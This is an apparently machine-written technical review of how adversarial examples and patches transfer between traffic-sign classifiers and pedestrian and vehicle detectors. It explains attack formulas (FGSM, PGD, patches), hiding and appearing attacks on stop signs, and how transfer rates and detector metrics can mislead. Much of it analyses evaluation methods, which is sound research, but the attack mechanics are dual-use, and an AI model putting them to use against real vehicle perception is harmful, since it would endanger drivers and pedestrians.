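# Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Models and Datasets in Autonomous-Driving Perception

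## What is a transferable adversarial example, and what do driving perception models compute?

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a neural network produces a wrong output, though a person can usually still recognise what the input shows. Researchers have studied such inputs closely in autonomous driving, where neural networks detect signs, pedestrians and vehicles in camera images and the rest of the car's software acts on the results. The most direct way to make an adversarial example is to use the network's parameters to calculate which changes to the image damage its output most. An outsider rarely has that access to the network inside a car, but adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another that the attacker has never inspected. The threat that a laboratory attack poses to a real vehicle depends largely on how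 often such transfer occurs.

### A stop sign, from start to finish

Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained several image classifiers on LISA, a collection of American traffic signs, and gave each of them a picture of a stop sign. One was a small network that they call CNN-STN. It labelled the clean picture "stop" with a confidence of 91%. They then picked a wrong answer, "speed limit 45", and computed the network's gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how the error changes when that pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Following the gradient step by step, they built up a pattern of noise on part of the sign. The altered sign still looked much like the original, and CNN-STN labelled it "speed limit 45" with a confidence of 99.99%. (The success did not survive the camera. When they printed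 the sign and filmed it from a shrinking distance, the success rate against the same network was zero.)

This is a white-box attack because the researchers crafted and tested it on one fully known model. It is also targeted, because they wanted the model to output a particular wrong label.

In a transfer attack, the attacker then feeds the altered picture, unchanged, to another classifier, such as ResNet18, whose parameters were not used to make it. CNN-STN is then called the surrogate (or source) model, and ResNet18 the target model. The example has transferred if ResNet18 gives any wrong label, and has transferred in the stricter, targeted sense if that label is "speed limit 45". Pavlitska and colleagues did not run this step. They computed a new pattern for every network, so the 89% confidence in "speed limit 45" that they report for ResNet18 is also a white-box result rather than evidence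 of transfer.

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, put the condition for untargeted transfer into symbols:

argmaxᵢ f_t(x_adv)ᵢ ≠ y, given argmaxᵢ f_s(x_adv)ᵢ ≠ y

Here x_adv is the altered image, y is the correct label, f_s is the surrogate, and f_t is the target. f(x)ᵢ is a model's score for class i, so "argmax" gives the class with the highest score. The condition after "given" restricts the count to images that fooled the surrogate, which affects any reported success rate.

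"Black-box attack" is a looser term. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses it for attacks in which the attacker can observe the target's outputs and so might refine an image over thousands of queries. In a transfer attack, the attacker sends the target no queries while crafting the image.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported transfer in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, working mainly with handwritten digits. Images they altered to fool one network also fooled a network with different layer sizes in 26% of cases, and a network trained on a separate half of the data in 6%. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added that different models often assign the same wrong label.

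### The attack as an optimisation problem

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the network's parameters to make its error small. An attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the image to make the error large:

maximise ℓ(f_s(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The clean image x is a list of pixel values, and the perturbation δ is a list of the same length that the attacker adds to it. The loss ℓ measures how wrong the surrogate's output is; for classifiers it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label y. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε caps it. The target model f_t does not appear in the problem, so any success the attacker has against it is a by-product of fooling the surrogate f_s.

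Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. Such a perturbation only just fools the network it was made for. When they increased the average pixel distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the 26% rate above rose to 98% and the 6% rate to 43%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors of about 3%. Transfer rates are therefore hard to compare unless the perturbations are the same size.

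Goodfellow and colleagues found a very cheap approximate solution. Close to x, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the pixels, so changing a pixel by a small amount changes the loss by that amount times the pixel's gradient. With a cap of ε on each pixel, the best move is then to shift every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method:

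x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss (the same quantity as ℓ), θ is the network's parameters, ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" replaces each entry with +1 or −1. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. A tiny ε can work because the effects of small changes to the pixels add up. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values, and the loss grows by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute values of all 3,072 gradient entries.

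The straight-line approximation gets worse as the image moves away from x. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x, and x_(k+1) = Clip{x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x_k, y))}

In this formula, k counts the steps and α is the step size. Clip keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and within the range that an image file can hold. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, they set α to 1 and took 20 steps for a budget of 16. In their tests on ordinary photographs, the one-step attack halved the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 even at the smallest budget, and the iterated attack reduced accuracy more at every budget below 48. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the desired wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss for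 that label. The stop-sign attack above is targeted, although Pavlitska and colleagues used a different optimiser and extra penalty terms.

In an adversarial patch, the attacker changes only a few pixels, but changes them as much as needed. An attacker can stick a patch on a road sign, which isn't possible with a change of one or two brightness levels spread over a whole camera frame.

x_adv = (1 − m)·x + m·p

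The mask m is the same size as the image, with a 1 at each pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else. The patch's pixel values are p, and the multiplications run pixel by pixel. The original image stays where m is 0, and the patch replaces it where m is 1. There is no ε, so the mask is the only limit on the attack. *DetectorGuard* (2021), a defence paper, limits the mask's size by requiring that a person can still recognise the object, and distinguishes patches on the object from those close to it and those far from it. Earlier attacks had succeeded even with the patch far from the object, because a detector's output for one spot also depends on the surrounding image. The noise on the stop sign combined the two ideas, using a mask to confine it to part of the sign and an added pattern that let the sign show through.

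### What a sign classifier outputs

To read a traffic sign, a perception system must find the sign in the camera image and decide which sign it is. A sign classifier does only the second task. It receives a small crop of the image, typically 32 by 32 pixels, and computes one raw score per class. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the largest number becomes the label. People commonly interpret that number as the classifier's confidence.

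A plain classifier has to choose from a fixed list of classes, even when the crop shows a brick wall, so an attack on it can only swap one label for another. The lists also differ between countries. The German benchmark GTSRB has 43 classes, none of them a speed limit of 45, so a stop sign altered to make an American classifier output "45" cannot cause the same error in one trained on GTSRB.

### How a detector works

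An object detector takes the whole image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a score. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how detectors usually produce this list. The network first generates a large number of candidate boxes. Each candidate has coordinates, an objectness score for whether the box contains any object, and a score for every class. Its final confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the highest class score. The detector discards candidates below a confidence threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually sit on the same object, so the detector then removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. This step compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Where the IoU exceeds a set limit, it keeps only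 the box with the higher confidence.

Suppose that three candidate boxes cover a stop sign, with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and that the threshold is 0.5. The detector discards the 0.3 box because it is below the threshold. The other two overlap heavily, so the detector returns only the 0.9 box, which has the higher confidence. If an attacker lowers that box's confidence from 0.9 to 0.4, the detector discards it but returns the 0.7 box instead, so it still detects the stop sign.

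A hiding attack, which makes a detector miss a real object, must push every candidate detection of that object below the detection threshold. An appearing attack, which makes a detector report an object that isn't there, needs only one candidate above the threshold. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) built both kinds of attack around stop signs in *Seeing isn't Believing*. Their hiding objective lowers the box confidence and the probability of the class "stop sign", and also pushes the network's internal features for the altered sign away from those for the clean one. The sign disappears from the output once either the confidence or the probability drops below its threshold. AdvPatch, an early patch for hiding people, had a simpler objective. According to Cao and colleagues, it worked best when it minimised the highest objectness score, which means always lowering the score of whichever candidate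 is currently strongest.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) calls the two attacks the disappearance attack and the creation attack. In its white-box test, a poster over a real stop sign kept the YOLO v2 detector from finding the sign in 202 of 236 indoor frames and 156 of 215 outdoor frames.

Appearing attacks must meet one further condition, because a genuine stop sign also makes a detector report a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people not mistake the object for the sign the detector reports. In its user study, 68% of participants saw a stop sign in one version of an earlier attack, so that version hardly counts as an attack under this condition. For the paper's own design, 21% did.

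### Three families of detector

One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO series and SSD, predict classes and box positions for the entire image in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for video. Zhao and colleagues note that Apollo, an open platform for autonomous driving, uses YOLO to detect traffic lights.

Faster R-CNN is the standard example of a two-stage detector. One network proposes regions that probably contain an object, and a later step assigns each region a class.

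Transformer detectors began with DETR, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020. DETR has a fixed number of slots, called queries, that draw on the whole image through attention, which weights some parts of the input more heavily than others. Each query returns either one box or "no object". Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so duplicates are rare and DETR does not use non-maximum suppression. RT-DETR is a later, faster version for real-time use.

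These differences affect what an attacker can optimise. An attacker can optimise for a lower objectness score only if the detector computes one. SSD and DETR do not compute one and instead treat "background" or "no object" as one more class.

### The datasets

Nine datasets matter most for the evidence on transfer. In GTSRB and LISA, the signs fill the picture, while TT100K (Tsinghua-Tencent 100K) has large street views in which the signs are small. COCO is a general collection of everyday photographs with 2.5 million labelled object outlines (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014, *Microsoft COCO*). It has a stop-sign class, and many ready-made detectors come trained on it. INRIA is a small set of photographs of people, on which researchers often train patches that hide pedestrians.

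The other four datasets come from cars on the road. KITTI is the oldest. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes* in Boston and Singapore to include both right-hand and left-hand traffic. About 12% of its annotated frames show night and 19% show rain. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) collected the videos in *BDD100K* from tens of thousands of American drivers, and roughly half of the videos show night driving. Audi released A2D2 in 2020. *Multi-modal Fusion Technology based on Vehicle Information* (2022) describes its routes as motorways, country roads and towns in southern Germany.

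| Dataset | Task | Country | Size | Image resolution (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Sign classification, 43 classes | Germany | 51,839 images | Varies; usually resized to 32 × 32 |
| LISA | Sign classification, 47 types, often cut to 16 | United States | Over 7,000 signs; 6,834 in the 16-class version | Usually resized to 32 × 32 |
| TT100K | Sign detection and classification | China | 100,000 images | 2,048 × 2,048 |
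| COCO | General object detection, including stop signs | Various | 328,000 images | About 574 × 485 |
| INRIA | Person detection | Various | 288 test images | About 631 × 647 |
| KITTI | Object detection from a car | Germany | 15,000 annotated frames | About 1,234 × 373 |
| BDD100K | Object detection from a car, 10 classes | United States | 100,000 videos, one annotated frame each | 1,280 × 720 |
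| nuScenes | Object detection from a car, 23 annotated classes | United States, Singapore | 40,000 annotated frames | 1,600 × 900 |
| A2D2 | Object detection and segmentation from a car | Germany | Over 41,000 labelled frames, 12,497 with 3D boxes | 1,920 × 1,208 |

Cao and colleagues averaged the resolutions for COCO, INRIA and KITTI over images in which a detector had found at least one person. The driving images are two to three times as wide as the person photographs, and a pedestrian and any patch they carry usually fill a much smaller part of a driving image.

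Training data affects what a detector finds even without an attack. Yu and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN detector on 30,000 daytime images from BDD100K, then tested it on daytime and non-daytime images from the same collection. Its average precision, the standard accuracy score for detectors, was 30.6 on the daytime images and 23.6 on the others.

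## How is transfer measured, and when does the measure mislead?

Researchers usually report transfer as a single percentage. That percentage depends on the two models, but also on how strong the attack was, how the researchers defined success and which images they left out of the count. Papers differ on all of this, so two published rates are seldom directly comparable.

### The transfer matrix

When an experiment covers several models, the results form a transfer matrix. Each row is a surrogate, each column is a target, and each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attacked test images that the target gets wrong. The diagonal cells, where the surrogate and target are the same model, give white-box results.

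The matrix below comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They attacked four classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), the iterated gradient attack started from a random point near the clean image, with a budget of 4 levels out of 255. All four classifiers had been trained on adversarial examples, which makes them harder to fool.

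| Surrogate ↓ / Target → | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32.2% | 1.4% | 8.4% | 3.6% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 6.8% | 14.2% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| ViT-B | 7.4% | 1.6% | 42.0% | 5.4% |
| Swin-B | 7.0% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 32.4% |

The matrix is not symmetric. Examples made on ConvNeXt-B fool ViT-B 7.4% of the time, while examples made on ViT-B fool ConvNeXt-B only 1.6% of the time. This is partly because ConvNeXt-B is hard to fool, since even an attacker with full (white-box) access succeeds on only 14.2% of images. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore also report a normalised rate, which divides the transfer rate by the target's own white-box rate. The normalised rates are 18% and 11%, a much smaller relative difference.

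A low transfer rate does not prove that the target model is safe. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) pointed out that a model can look robust to transferred examples simply because its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's.

An average over a transfer matrix can overstate transfer if it includes the diagonal, where the surrogate and target are the same model. The twelve transfer cells above average 5.8%, but including the diagonal raises the mean to 11.9%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of published transfer attacks, includes the surrogate in its "average" column. One targeted attack, SU, averages 10.8% there, but 3.4% without the surrogate, on which it succeeds for 100% of images.

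### Which images go into the count

In their survey, Gu and colleagues define the usual measure, the fooling rate, as Q/P, where P is the number of adversarial examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. This rate is conditional on fooling the surrogate, as is their formula for transfer. The survey's glossary and Wang, Ge and colleagues instead use an unconditional rate, the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Researchers must also decide how to treat images that the target misclassified before the attack.

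A hypothetical experiment shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures of traffic signs. The surrogate reads all the clean versions correctly, while the target misreads 100 of them. The attack is weak and fools the surrogate on only 200 of the altered pictures.

| | Attack fooled the surrogate | Attack did not fool the surrogate | All pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
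| Target wrong before and after | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Target right before, wrong after | 108 | 12 | 120 |
| Target right before and after | 72 | 708 | 780 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

After the attack, the target misreads 220 of the 1,000 pictures, an unconditional rate of 22%. Among the 200 that fooled the surrogate, it misreads 128, a conditional rate of 64%. If the researchers also remove the pictures that the target misread before the attack, the unconditional rate falls to 120 out of 900, or 13%, and the conditional rate to 108 out of 180, or 60%. So one paper could correctly report 13% and another 64% from the same experiment.

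The conditional rate suits an attacker who tests each example on the surrogate first and discards the failures. But it doesn't measure how often the attack produces a working example, so a method that succeeds on only a handful of easy images can score very well. The two rates converge when the attack fools the surrogate almost every time, as iterated attacks usually do. The one-step fast gradient sign method fools it less often. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, it made the surrogate, ResNet-50, misclassify 49.2% of images and another network, VGG-16, misclassify 54.6%, so at least some of the images that fooled VGG-16 did not fool the surrogate.

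Errors that a model makes without any attack can account for nearly all of a reported transfer rate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models and included a no-attack baseline. Their defended ImageNet targets misclassified 28.3% of images without any attack and 30.0% on average when attacked with examples made on undefended surrogates. The attacks added only 1.7 points, but a reader who saw only the 30.0% would think transfer was substantial.

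Subtracting clean errors can also change a comparison. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, defended targets misclassified 16.9% of images under the best attack made on an undefended surrogate and 29.5% under the best attack made on a defended surrogate, which is 1.7 times as many. Subtracting the 12.3% clean error rate from both figures raises the ratio to 3.7. Fenaux and colleagues cite this larger ratio to argue that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, badly underestimated transfer to defended models. The difference is 12.6 percentage points with or without the subtraction, and is probably more useful than the ratio.

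Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoid the problem by testing only on images that every compared model classifies correctly before perturbation. This selects fairly easy images, on which attacks may succeed less often than on ordinary ones.

### Goal, budget and choice of surrogate

In the same July 2026 paper, Wang, Zheng and colleagues criticise the protocol used in much of the work on image classifiers. Under this protocol, the attacker makes untargeted examples on a single ResNet-50, with a budget of 16 levels out of 255, and tests them on other networks. Wang's team reran seven attacks under this protocol and then tightened it. The strongest attack was OPS, which applies varied transformations to the image while optimising the perturbation.

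| Protocol | Average transfer of OPS | OPS on its own surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, budget 16 | 71.9% | 99.8% |
| Untargeted, budget 4 | 14.3% | 96.4% |
| Targeted, budget 16 | 11.7% | 100.0% |
| Targeted, budget 4 | 0.3% | 95.0% |

OPS kept working on its own surrogate throughout, so the fall reflects weaker transfer. But another attack in the study, AWT, produced the chosen label on its own surrogate for only 13.6% of images at the larger budget, so its targeted transfer rate of zero is weak evidence about whether successful examples would have transferred.

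The choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of attack. Plain PGD with a budget of 16 fooled the other networks on 6.2% of images when the surrogate was the ordinary ResNet-50. When the surrogate was a version of Swin-B trained to resist attacks, the same method fooled ordinary networks on 78.5% of images, more than any of the specialised attacks achieved from ResNet-50. A ranking of attacks based on one surrogate may therefore not hold for another.

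Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the common protocol can overstate genuine transfer. They argue that a perturbation with a large budget may simply spoil the image, so that many models fail without sharing a particular weakness. This is a reasonable suspicion, but the size of the change can't explain the 78.5% by itself, because in their own results both PGD perturbations had the same budget and the one from the ordinary ResNet-50 had little effect on the other networks. The pattern must matter too, and a pattern shaped on a robust model could either wipe out features that every network needs or exploit a weakness they have in common. Untargeted success rates don't distinguish between these two cases. The distinction matters less for road safety, since the classifier misreads the sign either way, but it matters a great deal for anyone who takes high transfer as evidence that two models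 work alike.

The common protocol can also mislead in the other direction, as Fenaux and colleagues' results show for defended targets. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) had already built a benchmark of more than 30 attacks on 25 networks to address unfair comparisons and too narrow a choice of models, which they criticized in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*.

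Even with many target models, an attack's ranking can depend on how the results are combined. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) scored attacks on 18 targets in three ways: whether an example fools the models' averaged output, how many models it fools, and whether it fools all of them. The ILA attack ranked first by number of models fooled but third from last against the averaged output. File format can also distort the results. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that several studies test images stored as floating-point numbers, which can hold fractions of a brightness level that are lost when the image is saved. They recommend saving each image as a PNG or JPG before testing it.

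### Differences between individual images

An average transfer rate of 36% could mean that every example has a 36% chance of transferring, or that about a third of them nearly always transfer and the rest nearly never do. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, studied this on CIFAR-10. They trained one surrogate and 100 targets with the same architecture and data, differing only in their random initial weights. They then perturbed each of 100 images in 100 different ways and counted how many targets each example fooled.

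The untargeted transfer rate averaged 36% but varied greatly from image to image. Its standard deviation was 0.45 across all 10,000 examples, but averaged 0.19 among perturbations of the same image. Whether an example transferred therefore depended heavily on its original image, and a different set of test images could give a very different rate for the same pair of models.

They next repeated the experiment with a second surrogate, again identical except for its starting weights, and asked how often matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome. For targeted transfer the answer was 82%, which sounds reassuring. Most of that agreement, however, came from examples that fooled no target at all. When Katzir and Elovici excluded those, agreement fell to 14%. (Leaving out shared failures can only lower the figure, so 14% is a harsh way to put it.)

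From this they argue that an attacker cannot predict whether a given example will transfer, and that transfer is a poor tool for anyone who can't risk failure. Their method limits how far this conclusion generalizes, because it produces examples that lie only just across the surrogate's decision boundary, the border between one label and the next. Szegedy and colleagues had found that such minimal perturbations transfer far less often than slightly larger ones, so an attacker who uses larger perturbations may find the outcome easier to predict.

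### Scoring a detector

Detectors can go wrong in more ways than classifiers, and the standard score, mean average precision (mAP), combines them all. To calculate it, researchers match each predicted box to a real object of the same class. If the two boxes have an IoU of at least 0.5, the prediction is a true positive (TP). A prediction without a match is a false positive (FP), and an object without a match is a false negative (FN). Two ratios follow:

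precision = TP / (TP + FP), and recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is its mean over the classes. Many papers also average over stricter IoU thresholds. The drop in mAP from clean to attacked images measures the strength of the attack.

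Mean average precision (mAP) is still commonly used to measure transfer. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), for example, uses it for digital tests. But missed objects, false detections and misplaced boxes can all lower mAP, and the score does not distinguish between them. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of radar images, therefore adds two measures, the share of real objects missed and the number of false boxes per image. With its patch, the detector missed 41% of objects and reported about one false box per image. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) also found mAP inadequate for comparing different types of patch, and added separate rates for objects that disappear and objects that change class.

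Many detector papers report an ASR as well, but the term covers different things. For hiding attacks, Cao and colleagues give it as

ASR = 1 − TP / TP′

where TP′ is the number of real objects. It is the share of objects for which the detector no longer returns a properly matched box, and surplus boxes do not affect it. For appearing attacks, *DisPatch* (2025) counts an image as a success if the detector reports at least one false box with a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. The same paper calculates mAP as if the patch were a real object, so in that setting a high mAP means that the attack worked.

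### The split pedestrian

Cao and colleagues (August 2025) argue that both mAP and ASR exaggerate the danger of hiding attacks. Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 200 pixels tall. With a patch on the pedestrian's chest, the detector returns one box around the top 80 pixels and another around the bottom 90, both at full width. Their IoUs with the true box are 0.4 and 0.45. Both fall below the 0.5 threshold, so they count as two false positives, and the pedestrian counts as missed. Average precision for this image is zero and ASR is 100%. Both scores are the same if the detector returns only the upper box. Yet in both cases it reports a person almost exactly where the pedestrian is standing, and Cao and colleagues expect that a car would still slow down or stop.

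They propose the practical attack success rate (PASR) instead. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box overlaps their true box at all, and an image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden:

PASR = (images with at least one hidden person) / (images in which the detector found a person before the attack)

The evaluation uses the detector's own output on the clean image as the "true" boxes, so a pedestrian the detector missed on the clean image can't count as hidden by the attack. But if the detector had mistaken a post for a person, losing that box would count as a successful attack.

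Their results show that the measures can rank attacks differently. The table gives results for three patches tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. AdvTshirt is an earlier patch designed for clothing, and T-SEA is a more recent method that aims for transfer from a single surrogate. Both used YOLO v2 as the surrogate. A strong attack gives a low mAP and high values for the other two measures.

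| Patch | mAP | ASR | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.5 | 17.0% | 23.1% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.9 | 36.5% | 44.9% |
| T-SEA | 53.4 | 32.4% | 26.0% |

T-SEA is clearly the stronger of the two attacks by mAP, slightly the weaker by ASR, and hardly better than random noise by PASR. Unlike mAP, ASR ignores surplus boxes, so T-SEA most likely makes Faster R-CNN produce extra or badly placed boxes around people it still partly detects. Cao and colleagues warn about this pattern.

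### Is PASR really the stricter measure?

For a single pedestrian, one pixel of overlap with a detected box is enough to make the attack a failure. In a crowd, the formula would count even an overlapping box drawn around a neighbour. This may be too strict. Cao and colleagues concede that a small overlap offers only weak cues, and they did not test how a braking system responds to one. If the box covers only half the pedestrian's height, a system that estimates distance from box height could place the pedestrian about twice as far away as they are. Measures based on boxes alone cannot show system-level success, which depends on whether the car stops.

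PASR can be lenient when applied to a whole image, because hiding one person is enough to count as a success. If a patch hides each pedestrian with a probability of 10%, independently of the others, its chance of success is 10% in an image with one pedestrian, 41% with five, and 65% with ten, even though it is no more effective against each pedestrian.

On driving data, the lenient half of PASR's definition, which counts images rather than people, often outweighs the strict half, which requires that no box overlap the person. A person with no overlapping box also lacks a properly matched one, so everyone hidden under PASR is also missed under ASR. If both measures counted people, PASR could therefore never be higher than ASR. Cao and colleagues trained T-SEA patches on eight surrogates, and on INRIA's ordinary photographs PASR is lower for all eight (24.5% against 53.4% with YOLO v2, for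 example). On the driving datasets, PASR is higher for six of the eight (50.6% against 46.2% with YOLO v3, for example), which only the switch from counting people to counting images can explain.

Cao and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that missing one critical pedestrian is enough to cause a collision. They cite the American safety standard FMVSS No. 127, which requires a 100% pass rate in a braking test. But the formula gives every pedestrian the same weight, whether far away on the pavement or directly in front of the car. Their attack, by contrast, focuses on the largest person box in each image, because that person is usually the nearest. A per-person rate with the zero-overlap rule, reported only for nearby pedestrians, would keep the good part of PASR and remove the crowd effect.

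### Control patches

An attack's score alone doesn't show how much the adversarial pattern contributes, because any patch hides part of the object it sits on. A detector may miss a pedestrian simply because the patch covers their chest. To measure the pattern's contribution, researchers need to test an ordinary patch of the same size in the same place. In the study by Cao and colleagues, patches of random noise produced a PASR of between 16% and 23%, depending on the detector. Against Faster R-CNN, T-SEA scored 26.0%, only 3 points above the noise patches, while AdvTshirt scored 44.9%, 22 points above them.

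The control patch's appearance also matters. A plain grey patch hides what is behind it without adding much contrast, so it mainly measures the effect of covering part of the scene. A white patch also adds a bright area with hard edges, which might itself disturb a detector. Random noise adds the fine texture that many adversarial patches have, without the optimisation. If an adversarial patch beats only the grey one, its advantage may come from brightness or texture, which an attacker would hardly need a surrogate model to produce.

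Apart from the patch, everything has to stay the same between the two tests. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) places some patches on people and others at random positions in the image, and fixes the random seed so that the images in different runs differ only in what the patches show. This is harder outdoors. Cao and colleagues filmed from a car as it approached a pedestrian at about 7 km/h, once with a blank sheet of paper and once with their printed patch. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed them for 2.3 continuous seconds when the patch was used. The car, camera, road and pedestrian were the same in both recordings, but they acknowledge that they could not fully control the light, the background or the car's exact position.

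## Why does an input made to fool one network fool another?

If an image made to fool the surrogate also fools the target, the two networks must have something in common. Researchers have looked for it in their gradients, decision boundaries and training data. These explanations are mostly compatible, since networks that learn similar features from similar data should have similar boundaries and gradients.

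### The first-order account

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, began with the straight-line approximation that also underlies the fast gradient sign method. Let g_s be the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the clean image, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss at the same image. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about

Δℓ_t ≈ δ · g_t

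The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The attacker doesn't know g_t, so they choose δ to suit g_s. Suppose the budget ε caps the perturbation's L2 norm, which is its ordinary length (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). The best move against the surrogate is a step of length ε along its gradient, δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖₂. Substituting this into the first formula gives

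Δℓ_t ≈ ε · (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖₂ = ε · ‖g_t‖₂ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with white-box access to the target would step along g_t itself, which makes cos θ equal to 1 and raises the loss by ε · ‖g_t‖₂. So the transferred effect is roughly the white-box effect multiplied by cos θ, the gradient alignment. The length of the surrogate's gradient cancels out. If the gradients are at right angles, the attack does nothing to the target, and if cos θ is negative, it makes the target more confident in the correct label.

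With an L∞ budget, which caps the change to each pixel, the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method on the surrogate, and the target's loss rises by

Δℓ_t ≈ ε · Σᵢ sign(g_s,i) · g_t,i

A pixel adds to the transferred effect if the two networks' gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts from it if the signs differ. In a white-box attack the signs always match, so every pixel adds to the effect.

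An image of three pixels might have the gradients g_s = (2, 1, −2) and g_t = (4, −2, −4). Their lengths are 3 and 6 and their dot product is 14, so cos θ is 14/18, or about 0.78. Their signs differ only at the middle pixel, which contributes 2 of the 10 units in the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient, g_t.

| Budget | White-box rise in the target's loss | Transferred rise | Ratio |
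|---|---|---|---|
| L2, ε = 0.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.78 |
| L∞, ε = 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The target misclassifies the image once its loss rises far enough for another label to score highest. If the loss must rise by 1.5, the white-box L2 attack succeeds and the transferred one fails. When ε is increased from 0.3 to 0.35, the transferred attack raises the loss by 1.63, so both succeed. A larger perturbation budget can therefore make up for poor alignment, which fits the steep increase in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their perturbations.

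### Gradient size, alignment and variance

The formula includes the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues added a third property, the variance of the surrogate's loss. They measured it by retraining the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data and recording how much its loss on the attacked image varied. If the variance is high, the attack may exploit a weakness found only in one particular surrogate.

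They tested all three on a small problem, telling handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on another 5,900, using methods that ranged from linear classifiers to neural networks with two layers of 50 neurons. Each method came in a weakly regularised and a strongly regularised version. (Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training.)

For every method, the strongly regularised target had smaller gradients and was harder to fool. Gradient alignment, which can be computed without running an attack, correlated with the ratio of the transferred error rate to the white-box error rate, as the formula predicts. Adversarial examples transferred less well from surrogates with high loss variance, so the simpler version of a model usually made the better surrogate, even with only a fifth of the training data. The main findings held on DREBIN,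 a collection of Android apps that includes malware.

Gradient size is comparable only between models trained by the same method. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients in the study but was not the most vulnerable model. Examples can also transfer without gradient alignment. On the digits, examples made on other models fooled random forests, which are sets of decision trees and have no gradient to align with. One tree checked whether a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack happened to raise that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

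Later work on photographs found that gradient alignment affects transfer but doesn't fully determine it. In *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, Miller and Vosoughi (2020) saved versions of surrogates throughout training on CIFAR-10 and used each version to attack five kinds of target. Transfer improved when gradient similarity jumped, about a third of the way through training, then got worse, although in many cases the similarity hardly fell. The fully trained surrogates had a more curved loss than the partly trained ones that transferred best, meaning that their gradients turned more quickly as the image changed. A regression on gradient similarity, curvature and the surrogate's architecture explained 68% of the variation in the targets' accuracy under attack.

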